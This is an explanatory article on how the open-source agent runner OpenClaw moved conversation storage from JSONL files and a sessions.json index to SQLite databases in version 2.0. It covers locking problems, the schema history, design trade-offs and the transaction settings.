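# OpenClaw 2.0's move of session storage to SQLite

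## OpenClaw and how it stored conversations before version 2.0

OpenClaw is an open-source program that runs an AI agent on its owner's computer or server. The owner connects it to a language model and to accounts such as email and messaging apps, then gives it jobs to do. OpenClaw keeps a record of what people write to it and what it does in reply. Until the summer of 2026, its stable releases kept that record in plain text files. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, keeps it in SQLite databases, and anyone who upgrades an older installation has to move the old record into them.

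*OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026), the project's announcement of the release, gives a small example of such a job. An agent watches a parent's inbox for emails from the children's school and sends the parent a Telegram message when one matters, for example because homework is due or there is an activity to prepare for. Even a job this small leaves a conversation on disk, because the parent can write back.

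### The Gateway, agents, sessions and transcripts

The Gateway is the part of OpenClaw that runs all the time. It receives messages, runs agents and manages their stored state. The apps in which people read and type (a Mac app, a browser app, a terminal interface) get the list of sessions from the Gateway, as OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive* explains. OpenClaw's *Session Management* (2026) already stated this rule in January of that year, when the project was still called Clawdbot. If the Gateway runs on a rented server, the conversation records are therefore on that server, not on the owner's laptop.

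In OpenClaw, an agent is an assistant with an id, a model and its own folder. An installation can have one agent, usually with the id `main`, or several. OpenClaw's sample output for its session commands has two agents, `main` and `work`, which use models from different companies.

A session is one continuing conversation with an agent, together with its settings and history. Each session has a key and an id. The key encodes where the conversation takes place. In examples from OpenClaw Tutorials, a third-party guide, a private Telegram chat between user 123456789 and the main agent has the key `agent:main:telegram:dm:123456789`, while a topic inside a Telegram group has a longer key that ends in the topic's number. Under the January 2026 rules, all of an agent's private chats shared one session, whose key for the main agent was `agent:main:main` by default. The Gateway uses the `dmScope`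 setting when it makes the key. The id identifies the current stretch of the conversation. According to OpenClaw's documentation at the time, when someone types `/new` or `/reset`, the session gets a new id and the agent starts again with an empty history in the same chat.

The transcript records, in order, a session's messages, the agent's tool calls (such as a mailbox search) and summaries of earlier conversation. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation outgrows that limit, OpenClaw summarizes the older part, which the project calls compaction.

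### The files on disk

Before version 2.0 each agent had a `sessions` folder on the Gateway's machine. With a single conversation in progress it looked like this:

```
~/.openclaw/agents/main/sessions/
    sessions.json
    <session id>.jsonl
    <session id>.jsonl.lock
```

`sessions.json` was the index. Its entry for each session key held the current session id and any other details OpenClaw needed without opening the conversation. OpenClaw's *Session state on disk* lists the contents of the database rows that have since replaced these entries: the time of last activity, on/off settings, and counts of tokens, the units of text that models process. justinhuangcode's *Sessions*, an outside developer's notes on the source code from when OpenClaw kept sessions in files, also lists labels, any special choice of model, and the "delivery context", which is roughly the address for replies.

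The `.jsonl` file stored the transcript in JSONL, a text format with one complete JSON record per line, so a new message could be added at the end without changing the earlier lines. A line for a user's message has fields for the role, the text and the time. In today's transcripts, each entry also has its own id and its parent's id, so that a conversation can branch from an earlier point. The old files seem to have worked the same way, since OpenClaw's *Database-First State Refactor*, the design document for the move to SQLite, mentions code for repairing the active branch of a JSONL transcript.

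As these files grew, OpenClaw dropped stale entries from the index, capped the number of entries, rotated large files and kept the folder within a disk budget. Owners could start the same upkeep by hand with `openclaw sessions cleanup`. They could also reset a conversation by deleting its key from `sessions.json` in a text editor or by removing its transcript. OpenClaw recreated whatever was missing when the next message arrived.

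A reset didn't necessarily erase the transcript. The notes for OpenClaw's *2026.7.1 beta.2* (2026) include a fix for reading archived transcripts with `.reset` in their names, so an old installation may well have more transcripts than sessions in its index.

### One message on its way through the files

Suppose the agent has sent its Telegram alert about the homework, and the parent writes back to ask when it is due.

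The message reaches the Gateway, which may process it before looking up the session. OpenClaw Playbook, a commercial guide that summarises the project's documentation, mentions discarding messages that a channel delivers twice and waiting a moment when someone sends several short texts in a row. The Gateway then works out the session key and looks it up in `sessions.json` to find the session id and, through it, the transcript. If this were the first message from a new chat, the Gateway would find no entry and would create one along with an empty transcript.

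The agent might still be working on something the parent asked in this session a minute ago. If so, the new message can wait in a queue or, depending on the settings, steer the work in progress.

When the message's turn came, the run took the session's lock by creating a `.jsonl.lock` file. The program that created the file could write to the transcript, and any other program that found it there had to wait. Without the lock, two runs could have appended to the same transcript at the same time, and the answer to one question could have ended up in the middle of another. OpenClaw took the lock before contacting the model, as shown by a fix in the 2026.7.1 beta to the handling of stop commands that arrive while a run is still acquiring the lock and has not yet sent a prompt. The fix is also good evidence that session locks were still in use in July 2026.

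The run now reads the transcript to rebuild the model's context. With a text file, this means parsing the lines back into records, which OpenClaw did on every turn for a long time. A fix in OpenClaw's *2026.6.9 beta.1* (2026) cached recently read transcripts to avoid the repeated work. The model answers, perhaps after a tool call that reopens the school's email, and OpenClaw appends the parent's question, any tool call and its result, and the reply to the transcript.

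OpenClaw also has to update the index, at least to correct the time of last activity. `sessions.json` is a single JSON document that covers all of an agent's sessions, so changing one entry generally means rewriting the whole file, which is more awkward than adding a line. If two sessions finish together and each writes back its own copy, the later write erases the earlier change.

The Gateway queued changes to the index in memory and wrote them to disk in order, using code in `store-writer.ts`. The design document describes this write queue as "in-process", meaning that it could order the Gateway's own writes but not those of another program that opened the same file.

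Finally, the Gateway sends the reply to Telegram, splitting it if it is longer than the channel allows. By then, a single question has led to writes in both the transcript and the index. Text files offer no way to ensure that either both writes succeed or neither does, so a power cut at the wrong moment could leave the new reply in the transcript without the matching update to the index.

### SQLite in plain terms

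SQLite is a database engine that runs as a library inside the program using it, so there is no database server to install or maintain. It keeps a whole database in one main file. OpenClaw runs on Node.js, a common platform for JavaScript programs, and the design document specifies the SQLite module that comes with Node.

The main file contains tables, which have rows and columns like a spreadsheet. One table can have a row for each session, and another can have a row for each transcript entry. To update a session's time of last activity, the program changes only that session's row. It can also read, for example, the last fifty entries of a conversation without starting from the top.

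SQLite saves changes in transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect wholly or not at all. In the homework example, the new transcript entries and the updated session row can belong to one transaction. If the power fails before that transaction is complete, neither the entries nor the row update is saved, so the transcript and the session row stay consistent. SQLite allows only one transaction at a time to write to a given database, and it enforces this with locks that also apply to other processes that open the database through SQLite.

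In the mode OpenClaw normally uses, SQLite first records changes in a companion file, the write-ahead log (WAL), whose name ends in `-wal`, and merges them into the main database file from time to time. This lets other parts of the program keep reading during a write. The newest data may for a while exist only in the companion file, so a copy of the main file alone, taken while the Gateway is running, can lack the latest messages. The log also depends on memory shared between processes on one machine, which a network drive can't provide, so the 2026.6.9 beta switched write-ahead logging off on network filesystems.

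A SQLite file can also carry a schema version, a number that lets the program identify the file's table layout. OpenClaw raises this number when the layout changes and publishes a history of the changes and the releases in which they appeared.

### Which release stored what

"OpenClaw 2.0" is a name for release v2026.8.1, which came out on 30 August 2026. The version number starts with the year and month, but its last part isn't the day.

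According to Rudolph, OpenClaw had shipped 106 releases in 230 days before version 2.0, about one every two days, and then went nearly seven weeks without shipping. That puts v2026.7.1, the last stable release before the gap, around the middle of July. Version 2.0 contained over 16,000 pull requests, the code changes that contributors propose, from 933 people, 569 of them first-time contributors. This was roughly half of all the pull requests the project had ever merged. The new storage arrived with a rebuilt browser app, simpler installation and changes to nearly every other part of the program. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, still put the storage change first and told readers to make a verified backup before upgrading.

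No stable release before 2.0 kept sessions in SQLite, but the betas leading up to 2.0 did. The evidence comes from two editions of the schema history in OpenClaw's *Database schemas*, one from shortly before version 2.0 shipped and a later one that lists stable release numbers in place of the betas.

| Release | Sessions and transcripts | State of the SQLite databases |
|---|---|---|
| v2026.5.30-beta.1 | Text files | First shared-state database and first agent databases, both at schema 1 |
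| v2026.6.1 | Text files | Agent databases reach a stable release |
| v2026.7.1 | Text files | Both kinds still at schema 1 |
| v2026.7.2-beta.1 | SQLite | Sessions and transcripts move in with agent schema 4; this beta goes up to schema 7 |
| v2026.7.2-beta.2 | SQLite | Agent schema 9 |
| v2026.8.1 (version 2.0) | SQLite | First stable release with sessions in the agent databases |

From v2026.6.1 onwards, an agent could have a database, `openclaw-agent.sqlite`, while its conversations were still in the `sessions` folder. OpenClaw used the database for other data first. The 2026.6.9 beta, for example, imported the default agent's saved logins for model providers into SQLite. Finding the database on disk therefore doesn't show that the conversations are in it.

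The notes to the same June beta also list a series of internal changes under the word "seam". Developers were making the many parts of the code that read sessions use one common interface. Users would have seen no difference, but this kind of work lets a project replace the underlying storage later.

There is no release v2026.7.2. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes*, the 2026.7.2 betas shipped as v2026.8.1. For people on stable releases, any warning in the documentation that an owner cannot simply go back after updating to 2026.7.2 therefore applies to v2026.8.1.

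The design document, which dates from May and June 2026, marks sessions and transcripts as "clean", meaning that the running program no longer touched the old files. This was true of a development branch, but the stable releases kept writing JSONL transcripts until the end of August. According to the document, the layout had not shipped, and developers were to leave the schema version at 1.

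## Why the project replaced files with a database

The developers had already chosen SQLite by 30 May 2026, the date of an early copy of the design document on OpenClaw's site. The document sets out the new layout and a long list of file-handling code to delete, but it doesn't argue for SQLite. It gives reasons for some individual choices, and readers have to infer the rest from what the developers removed. The best evidence of why they replaced the files is in earlier fixes and bug reports, which describe how file storage failed in use.

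The announcement of version 2.0 doesn't mention SQLite. Rudolph writes only that the pace of work had outgrown OpenClaw's foundation, and that the team wanted to share tasks and hand them to each other.

### The index grew without limit

The message attached to OpenClaw's fix #13083 describes how the constant rewriting of `sessions.json` affected a busy installation. OpenClaw never removed old entries from the file, and each entry held large objects, such as a copy of the agent's skills (the instruction packages it can use). The heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, triggered several full rewrites each time. Once the file passed 50 MB, parsing it blocked everything else in the Gateway for so long that Telegram's requests timed out and the bot was effectively down.

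The fix let OpenClaw drop entries unused for 30 days, keep only the 500 most recent, and set the file aside when it exceeded 10 MB. By default, it enforced none of these limits and only warned a user whose active session was due for removal. Sessions from finished scheduled jobs got a separate limit of 24 hours.

The complaints continued. Wu Long's *When Your Agent Slowly Eats All the Memory* describes issue #55334, which, judging by its number, someone seems to have filed well after the fix. A Gateway's memory use grew from 200 MB to 660 MB in seven minutes and 850 MB in half an hour, and the Gateway later stopped responding. It had 22 skills and 12 scheduled jobs, and often started sub-agents, which are helper agents for part of a task. The index still held 78 finished sub-agent sessions, each with its own copy of the skills. That is far below the cap of 500, so the cap probably wouldn't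 have helped even with enforcement switched on.

Some users wrote their own fixes. *Session Hygiene*, an add-on from ClawHub, a registry of OpenClaw skills, moves old entries out of the index every six hours. Its description mentions heavy installations reaching 200 MB and 7,000 sessions within weeks.

OpenClaw's developers therefore state in the design document that code should change single rows rather than rewrite whole stores. They also deleted the code that pruned sessions by age and count, and the code that truncated transcript files. The document doesn't explain why. Presumably thousands of idle rows do little harm when the program reads only the row it needs. But they still take up disk space, and an entry that contains its own copy of 22 skills is no smaller in a database.

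### Lock files that stayed behind

OpenClaw's fix #14498 has the most detailed figures on locking. They cover three hours on an installation with 1,159 sessions, which had 25 lock timeouts and 157 stuck sessions. The stuck sessions waited 388 seconds on average, and the longest waited 1,031 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The delays came mostly from parts of the Gateway competing for the same lock file. While one part was reading or writing `sessions.json`, others timed out after waiting ten seconds for the lock.

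That fix was titled as a replacement of the lock file with a queue in the Gateway's memory, but its final code kept the lock file behind the queue to protect against other programs. By July 2026, OpenClaw's documentation described a queue for the index with no lock file, and a cached copy of `sessions.json` so that the Gateway didn't have to reread the file for every change. The worst of the slowness could therefore be fixed without a database, but only by giving up the protection against other programs.

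Transcript locks failed in a different way. A run took the `.jsonl.lock` file before calling a model, and if the call never returned, for example because the provider's quota ran out midway, the run never released the lock. OpenClaw treated a lock as abandoned only if the process that created it had died. That process was the Gateway, which was still running, so the lock always looked valid. In fix #18060, the developers added a watchdog that checked once a minute and released any lock held for more than five minutes, along with a cleanup at startup and a check in Doctor. But the five-minute limit is a guess. If an agent works for longer than that, a second run could write to the same transcript.

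Interrupted commands also left locks behind. bluebirdback's *Multi-instance session lock timeout causes slow or missing replies* reports this from a group of Gateways running version 2026.2.27. After repeated `openclaw agent --local` commands, some overlapping or cut short, later commands hung or failed with "session file locked", and Telegram users got slow replies or none. ClawHub's *Neckr0ik Session Healer* add-on mainly finds and deletes leftover lock files.

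SQLite also uses locks, but the operating system releases them when a process dies, so a crash can't leave one behind. The design document also calls for short write transactions that don't wait for anything external, so it's fairly safe to infer that a hung model call shouldn't be able to hold a database lock. The document states that SQLite now handles competing writes and that the session lock files are gone.

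### File paths as identity

The old code often identified a conversation by a file path. Functions and some of the hooks through which plugins react to events passed around the path of `sessions.json` or of a transcript. Without that path, they could not identify the conversation. OpenClaw's *fix(sessions): guard withSessionStoreLock against undefined storePath* made the locking code stop with a clear error when it received no path.

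The session files also had security faults. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's unsanitized session ID enables path traversal in transcript file operations* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, versions up to 2026.2.9 built the transcript's path from a session id without checking the id, so one containing `../` could lead to a file outside the sessions folder. The entry rates this fault as medium under version 3 of the CVSS severity scale and high under version 4. GitLab's *OpenClaw session transcript files were created without forced user-only permissions* (2026) describes another fault, which let other users of the same machine read new transcripts, including any passwords or keys in tool output.

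The new design identifies a transcript by its agent id and session id. The reason given in the design document is that a leftover path to a JSONL file can no longer determine where a run writes. It is unclear whether the two advisories influenced the developers. The change removes the first fault, because an id used only as a value in a database query can't lead to another file. It doesn't remove the second, because a database is also a file and needs the right permissions. The change also didn't end mistakes with paths. The developers had to stop OpenClaw from creating databases in a folder named `undefined` when a setting was missing.

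The project also rejected a compromise in which old code could have kept passing a path-like address, of the form `sqlite-transcript://...`, while the data was stored in SQLite. The document bans these addresses from the running program and its tests, and an automated check rejects new code that contains them.

### Reply addresses in several places

The old index entry could hold the reply address in the `origin` field, in several fields whose names began with `last`, and in the delivery context. Some code instead parsed the session key for pieces such as `:group:` or `:thread:`. These sources could conflict. When every private chat shares the session `agent:main:main`, the key also doesn't identify the person waiting for an answer.

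The developers moved the channel, account and conversation into separate database columns. They said they did this so that out-of-date JSON could not bring back an old delivery target. For an agent that reads someone's email, a reply to the wrong chat could be a serious leak. The change also affects permissions, because OpenClaw can allow different tools in different groups. It used to work out the group from the session key. In the new design, it ignores a group ID supplied by the caller unless a database row confirms it.

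### About a hundred kinds of file

The problem extended beyond sessions. The design document ends with a list of roughly a hundred file names and patterns for old stores that new code must not write to. The list covers scheduled jobs, paired devices, approvals, voice triggers, Telegram stickers, Microsoft Teams polls and much else.

The old backup command needed a list of session and scheduler files to skip when it archived a running system. Copying many changing files one after another can produce a backup whose parts date from different moments, which is probably why the list existed. SQLite can take a consistent snapshot of a whole database while the program runs, so the developers dropped the list.

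Data can stay scattered after a move to SQLite. On their development branch, the developers first built separate SQLite files for tasks and for plugin data, each with its own code for opening the file and setting permissions. They then merged these files into the shared-state database and deleted the duplicate code.

### The main choices

The design uses one shared database and a separate one for each agent. According to the document, the shared database provides a single view of the installation, and the agent databases keep writes of large transcripts and working files out of its queue. SQLite allows only one writer at a time per file, so if everything were in one file, an agent saving a large result would hold up every other agent. However, with write-ahead logging, a power cut during a change to two database files can leave the change in one but not the other. Transcripts are in the agent's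 database and the queue of outgoing messages is in the shared one, so a crash could leave a reply saved in the transcript but missing from the queue.

The document says `openclaw.json` remains the one normal configuration file but doesn't explain why. Users' workspaces, Git repositories, plugin manifests, other programs' credentials, and logs that people watch as they grow also stay as files. A person or another program opens most of these directly, which may be why the configuration stays in a file too. A text file is also easier to repair when OpenClaw won't start.

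Many projects change storage gradually and let the program look in the new place first, then in the old. The developers forbade this "dual-read" stage for the running program. The document states this as a rule without defending it, but the rule has clear advantages. If a file and a database row disagreed, the program would need a way to decide which was right, and a forgotten file could bring back a conversation that its owner had deleted. The developers would also have had to keep the code for locks, pruning and paths. The drawback for owners is that the upgrade happens in one step and the document doesn't require a way to export sessions back to the old files, which is why Pogorelec warns that sessions created after the migration won't appear in an older build.

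Under the design document, only Doctor may read the old files, and only after a verified backup. The program shouldn't start without a device's old identity file because, according to the document, it would create a new identity and break existing pairings. The same reasoning fits conversations. In one edition of OpenClaw's documentation, startup stops when it finds old session files, "instead of serving empty history", and prints the Doctor command to run. In another, OpenClaw's Gateway runs Doctor's import itself at startup, which departs from the original rule, although the import is still part of Doctor.

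The document doesn't compare SQLite with other databases, but SQLite has no server to manage, which suits a program that people install on a laptop. By 30 November 2026, OpenClaw's documentation listed PostgreSQL, which runs as a server, as a second option for both kinds of database, with SQLite still the default.

### The case for plain files

In February 2026, is-Xiaoen (2026) proposed a SQLite store for PicoClaw, a separate project. A collaborator with the username yinwm praised the code but asked, "Do we really need SQLite?" yinwm argued that PicoClaw's JSON storage failed because one function took the wrong kind of lock, and that a much simpler change would fix it. yinwm also listed successful tools that store plain text, including VS Code and Claude Code, although Git, which is also on the list, compresses most of what it stores. The main argument is still good, and OpenClaw's history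 partly supports it, because the in-memory queue and the cache fixed much of the slowness. But they couldn't make the index and the transcript change together, and they did nothing about the other stores.

Text files also give users direct control over their conversations. They can search every conversation with `grep`, watch one grow with `tail`, copy it to another machine or correct it in an editor. All of this stops working when the transcripts move to SQLite, as do scripts that read JSONL. Session Hygiene would find no live index to trim, and Session Healer would find no locks. The design document also removes transcript paths from several plugin hooks and drops a feature that exported conversations as Markdown for a separate search tool.

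The project kept some ways to export data as files. The `/export-session` command writes a conversation as a self-contained HTML page, and support bundles can still contain JSONL records of what an agent did. The schema reference of 22 September 2026 also lists Markdown and JSON exports for recorded meetings, which OpenClaw stores separately from conversations. These exports are good enough for reading or sharing a conversation, but they don't replace JSONL for scripts, because the design document rules out a general JSONL export of sessions and the HTML page no longer offers a JSONL download.

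A script can request sessions from the Gateway or open the database with SQLite's command-line tool. Transcript entries are still stored as readable JSON text in their rows, but the table layout keeps changing. Sessions entered the agent databases at schema 4, and the September reference already describes schema 19. A script that depends on the layout may need repairs after an update.

### Hermes Agent made a similar move

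Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, also moved from one JSONL file per session to SQLite. According to Nous Research's *Session Storage*, each profile (a separate set of configuration and data) now has a SQLite file named `state.db` that holds session details and complete message histories. Hermes also indexes messages for full-text search, which partly replaces searching text files with `grep`. OpenClaw's design document describes transcript search as useful but leaves it for later.

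Hermes also shows that writes can still have to wait with SQLite. Several processes open the same database, and when they retry blocked writes at the same intervals, they keep colliding. Hermes therefore waits for a random period between attempts. It keeps trying to save a transcript for up to 60 seconds. If that fails, the agent's turn ends with an error, and on Linux, Hermes logs which process held the lock. OpenClaw's design sets a 30-second wait instead.

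Even with a database, both projects still had to decide which process could write to it, and both have since moved towards a single writer. In Hermes, only the gateway writes conversations. OpenClaw's documentation of 30 November requires command-line tools and plugin processes to send their changes through the Gateway, or to take exclusive control while the Gateway is stopped.

### The startup figures don't measure SQLite

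According to figures released with version 2.0, the browser app makes 45 JavaScript requests during startup, down from 140, and starts in 575 milliseconds, down from about 1.6 seconds. Pogorelec points out that these figures come from a simulated chat against a stand-in for the real Gateway, with a 50-millisecond delay added to the connection. A test like this doesn't use the Gateway's session storage.

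The missing requests could explain most of the gain. Browsers usually open six connections at a time to a server over HTTP/1.1, the protocol in the test, so 95 requests take about 16 rounds. At 50 milliseconds of delay per round, that adds up to 0.8 seconds of the total saving of about one second. This rough estimate doesn't assume any speedup from the database. The faster startup also relies on a partial copy of the transcript that the app saves, unencrypted, in the browser's profile.

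There appears to be no published benchmark comparing OpenClaw's file storage with its SQLite storage. Some operations should be much faster in SQLite, especially changing one session among thousands or reading the end of a long conversation. Adding a message may well be slower, because appending a line to a text file takes very little work, whereas the new design checks for duplicates, finds the preceding entry and updates more than one table.

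Large reads also still occur. OpenClaw's session documentation lists moving some of the code that reads live conversations to a more efficient method as future work, and a request for history over HTTP returns the whole conversation unless the caller sets a limit. On Linux, the November version logs a warning when a single read operation loads 64 MiB or more from disk.

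## How sessions are stored in the new databases

In version 2.0, an installation with the agents `main` and `work` has three databases, the shared-state database and one for each agent:

```
~/.openclaw/
    state/openclaw.sqlite
    agents/main/agent/openclaw-agent.sqlite
    agents/work/agent/openclaw-agent.sqlite
```

These paths come from the September 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Database layout*, and they were the same in the July betas. The inner `agent` folder is next to the old `sessions` folder, which is still used for legacy files and archived transcripts. While the Gateway runs, each database normally also has a write-ahead log and a small file ending in `-shm` that indexes the log.

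The shared-state database holds the data for the installation as a whole, such as approvals, paired devices, scheduled jobs, plugin data and the queue of outgoing messages. It also lists the agent databases. It stores transcripts of recorded meetings, but not ordinary conversations.

The agent database holds that agent's sessions and transcripts, its records of outside chats, its logins for model providers and its memory indexes. The memory itself is in text files in the agent's workspace. To make those files searchable, OpenClaw cuts them into chunks and stores an embedding of each chunk, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. OpenClaw can rebuild the indexes from the files, but it has no other source for the transcripts. Because the database also contains logins, an owner who sends someone a copy to help with debugging may be sending credentials too.

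Each database also has a `schema_meta` row that records the database's role, its agent's id and the OpenClaw build that last wrote the row. The program can use this row to identify which agent's database it has opened, without relying on the folder name.

### Nodes, windows and outside chats

The design document is a poor guide to the released tables. For example, it puts the login tables in the shared database, and its session tables have since changed. According to OpenClaw's *Agent schema history*, agent schema 14 reorganized sessions into "logical session nodes" and "generation windows", and v2026.8.1 already included this change. The table names in the right-hand column come from OpenClaw's documentation between July and November.

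| What a row describes | June design document | Released databases |
|---|---|---|
| A session's settings and other details | `session_entries` | `session_nodes` |
| One stretch of a session, with its own session id | `sessions` | `session_windows` |
| Which session id is current for a key | `session_routes` | A field in the session row |
| A chat outside OpenClaw | `conversations` | `conversations` |
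| A link between a session and an outside chat | `session_conversations` | Still present, but under an unconfirmed name |
| A transcript entry | Transcript events | `transcript_events` |
| An entry's place on the current branch | No table | `session_transcript_active_events` |

OpenClaw's documentation uses "node" and "window" without defining them, but their meanings are fairly clear from its rules for resets and deletions. A node is the session as users know it, and its key stays the same. A window is one stretch of that session. When someone types `/new`, the session keeps its node and moves to a new window with a new session id. The old window can stay in the database with its transcript. Deleting the session removes the node and the records that depend on it.

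A node stores the session's details as JSON in the `entry_json` column and repeats some of them in ordinary columns, which SQLite can search and sort quickly. A script that reads these copies may get a different value from the one in the JSON. For example, according to the October edition of OpenClaw's *Database layout*, a run cut short by a restart has the status `interrupted` in the JSON but `failed` in the indexed column.

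At first, the JSON also included a copy of the agent's skills, the same data that had enlarged `sessions.json`. Since v2026.9.7, a separate table, `session_entry_snapshots`, has held the skills, the system-prompt report and a baseline for comparing changes. OpenClaw can now list sessions without reading this data.

The link to outside chats matters most when several people share a session. Suppose both parents write to the agent on Telegram and both private chats lead to `agent:main:main`. That one session is linked to two rows in `conversations`, one for each parent's chat. In OpenClaw's design, both chats have the role `participant`, and `primary_conversation_id` points to the one that should get the next reply. A uniqueness rule prevents the same chat from getting a second row under another id. Released versions keep the pointer in `session_windows`, and schema 11 added a delivery address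 column to `conversations`.

### The transcript as a tree

Each transcript entry has an id and a `parentId`, the id of the entry it follows. Here is how the homework conversation might look after the owner has gone back and asked something different:

| id | parentId | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | none | Question about the homework |
| e2 | e1 | Mailbox search |
| e3 | e2 | Search result |
| e4 | e3 | Answer |
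| e5 | e4 | Follow-up question about sports day |
| e6 | e4 | Follow-up question about the maths test |

The owner asked about sports day (e5), then rewound the conversation to e4 and asked about the maths test instead (e6). Both questions have e4 as their parent, so the transcript has two branches. The model should now receive e1 to e4, then e6. A plain list would either have lost e5 or given the model both questions.

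To find the current branch from these rows alone, a program has to start at e6 and follow the parents back one at a time, which is slow in a long conversation. Agent schema 10 therefore added `session_transcript_active_events`, a ready-made list of the entries on the current branch. OpenClaw can discard this list and rebuild it from the transcript. According to OpenClaw's September schema reference, if the list is out of date, readers get an error telling them to try again while a repair runs.

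By September the list also had a column, `context_eligible`, that records whether an entry can enter the model's context. A value of 1 means it can, and 0 means the entry is activity only for display. An empty value means OpenClaw hasn't classified the entry yet.

OpenClaw stores a compaction summary as another entry in the transcript. When it rebuilds the context, it uses the summary in place of the older messages, which can stay in the database for people to read. File-based versions could write a second copy of the transcript during compaction, with `.checkpoint.` in its name. In September, OpenClaw recorded a checkpoint as metadata instead of making that copy, and by October it no longer kept a separate checkpoint record.

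OpenClaw describes transcripts as append-only. Normal conversation only adds to them, but the program can also replace a transcript or remove its end. Schema 13 added markers to track these rewrites.

Version 2.0 stored each entry as JSON text in the `event_json` column. Since v2026.9.6, OpenClaw has compressed entries between 1 KiB and 4 MiB when this saves at least 64 bytes and 10 percent, and stored the result in `event_zstd`. A script that selects only `event_json` now gets no error but misses the compressed entries, which are likely to include long tool results.

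Since v2026.9.5, an owner can also let OpenClaw move old transcripts out of the database into compressed JSONL files under `sessions/cold/`. This option is off by default. When it is on, those files hold real conversation history, so deleting them as leftovers from the old format would destroy it.

### Agent id and session id instead of a path

OpenClaw uses the agent id to find the database and the session id to find the transcript inside it. The session key can't replace the session id because the key stays the same after a reset. In the October version, OpenClaw checks a queued message's session again just before writing, so if someone types `/new` while the message is waiting, it can't end up in the new conversation's history.

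Session keys can also be ambiguous. An older database may store a session under the short key `global`, while newer code uses `agent:main:global`. OpenClaw can keep using the old row under its old key. If both rows exist, it rejects the write and leaves both unchanged, because merging two histories on a guess would be hard to undo.

Paths still have some uses. According to OpenClaw's command reference, the `openclaw sessions --store` command accepts an old path ending in `sessions.json`, finds the database that replaced that file, and reports the path it read. The Gateway also needs a path to open a database, but then tracks the file by its identity on disk, which includes the number the filesystem gave it. If someone replaces the database with a copy of the same name during a run, the run's writes don't move to the copy.

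### The homework question as database writes

Suppose the parent's question about the homework arrives from Telegram again, this time at a Gateway with SQLite storage. OpenClaw doesn't publish a full list of the rows it writes for an ordinary message. The descriptions of individual tables are enough for a simplified reconstruction:

```
BEGIN IMMEDIATE
  read    session_nodes                      is this still the right session?
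  insert  transcript_events                  the parent's question
  insert  transcript_event_identities        its id, to catch duplicates
  insert  session_transcript_active_events   its place on the current branch
  update  session_windows                    time of last activity
  update  session_nodes                      claim for finishing the reply
COMMIT
```

Before this transaction starts, the Gateway does everything that might take time, such as identifying the session or fetching an attachment. OpenClaw's rules for contributors require this order. They also require the code inside a write transaction to be synchronous, so it can't pause to wait for Telegram or a model. Because something may have changed during the preparation, the code rereads the important rows once it has permission to write. The Gateway notifies the browser app and other viewers of the new message only after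 the commit.

OpenClaw then calls the model outside any transaction, and writes the agent's tool calls and answer to the transcript in later transactions. A single transaction for the whole exchange would block all other writes to the agent's database until the model finished answering.

If the Gateway crashes before the first `COMMIT`, none of these changes are saved. The parent's question is then missing from the transcript, and the agent can answer it only if Telegram delivers it again or the Gateway had already saved it elsewhere. OpenClaw's *Integrity, troubleshooting, and recovery*, from October, mentions a durable intake for channel messages in the shared database, which should cover this case.

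A crash during the model call leaves the question in the transcript without an answer. In the October version, the transaction that saves an eligible question also records a claim that lets the Gateway finish the work after a restart. Earlier releases relied on a `running` status in the session row, which could remain in the database after a crash even though no run was active. OpenClaw now changes these stale statuses to `interrupted`.

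A crash can also leave a saved answer missing from the outgoing queue, which is in the other database. Version 2.0 has a table for deliveries in progress, `conversation_deliveries`, in the agent's own database. If OpenClaw writes to this table in the same transaction that saves the answer, a restarted Gateway can find the unsent message. The documentation doesn't specify whether the two writes share a transaction.

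Suppose a scheduled job of the same agent finishes while the Gateway is saving the parent's question. The job's result goes into the same database, so its transaction waits until the first one commits, which should normally take a few milliseconds. If the job belonged to `work`, it would write to a different file and wouldn't have to wait for this transaction.

`BEGIN IMMEDIATE` takes the write lock at the start of the transaction. With a plain `BEGIN`, a transaction can read first and try to take the lock later. If another program changes that data in between, SQLite rejects the write and the work has to start again. Because the job takes the lock before reading, it reads the session as the parent's message left it.

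Some changes start from a copy of the session row that the program read before it took the lock. For these, the design document specifies that the program should check whether the row has changed since then and, if it has, retry a limited number of times.

SQLite has no queue for waiting writers. Each one retries after a pause, so a later writer can go ahead of an earlier one. By 30 November, OpenClaw had added its own first-come, first-served queue for many writes. This is partly a return to the earlier arrangement, because `sessions.json` also had a write queue, and the design document had described its removal as a benefit. SQLite's lock still protects the file if another program bypasses the new queue.

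### What the settings protect and what they give up

According to the design document, OpenClaw opens the shared database in WAL mode with `synchronous=NORMAL`, `busy_timeout=30000` and `foreign_keys=ON`. The agent databases presumably use the same settings.

In SQLite's write-ahead logging (WAL) mode, a user can scroll through old messages while the agent saves its answer. Each read returns the data as it was when the read began. This mode uses an extra log file, which can grow if a long read prevents SQLite from clearing it.

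`synchronous=NORMAL` controls how often SQLite makes the operating system put data safely on the disk. In WAL mode, SQLite skips this step for most commits and does it when merging the log into the main file, which makes saving a message faster. If only the Gateway crashes, committed messages survive because the operating system still has them and will write them to disk. If the power fails, the last few commits can disappear even though the program had reported success. SQLite then returns to an earlier consistent state, so the transcript and the session row still match, but the parent's latest question may be missing from both. The stricter `FULL` setting would prevent most of these losses but require a disk sync for every commit. `NORMAL` seems reasonable for a chat history. It is riskier for a record that an agent has already sent an email, since the agent might send it again after a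 power cut.

The busy timeout is 30,000 milliseconds, so a writer retries for up to 30 seconds before reporting that the database is locked. IronClaw, a separate project that uses a relative of SQLite, waits five seconds and, according to its documentation, can time out when many writes compete. A longer limit avoids needless failures, but OpenClaw's SQLite calls are synchronous, so a thread waiting for a lock can do nothing else. A 30-second wait on the Gateway's main thread would look to users like a frozen program.

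The timeout therefore helps only if write transactions are short, and Willison (2023) quotes the developer Ben Johnson's advice to keep them short. Transactions can also run long for a less obvious reason, when a database worker holds the lock while it waits for the busy main thread to approve a commit. OpenClaw had dealt with this by late November. For writes that record a channel's identity, the worker now waits at most one second, then rolls back and tries again with fresh data, making at most three attempts.

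Foreign keys are rules that tie one row to another. For example, a transcript entry must belong to an existing session window, and deleting a session can automatically delete the rows that depend on it. SQLite leaves foreign key checks off unless a program turns them on for each connection. The checks make deletion slower, and they work only inside one database file, so OpenClaw's own code has to check that an outgoing message in the shared database still has a session in the agent's database.

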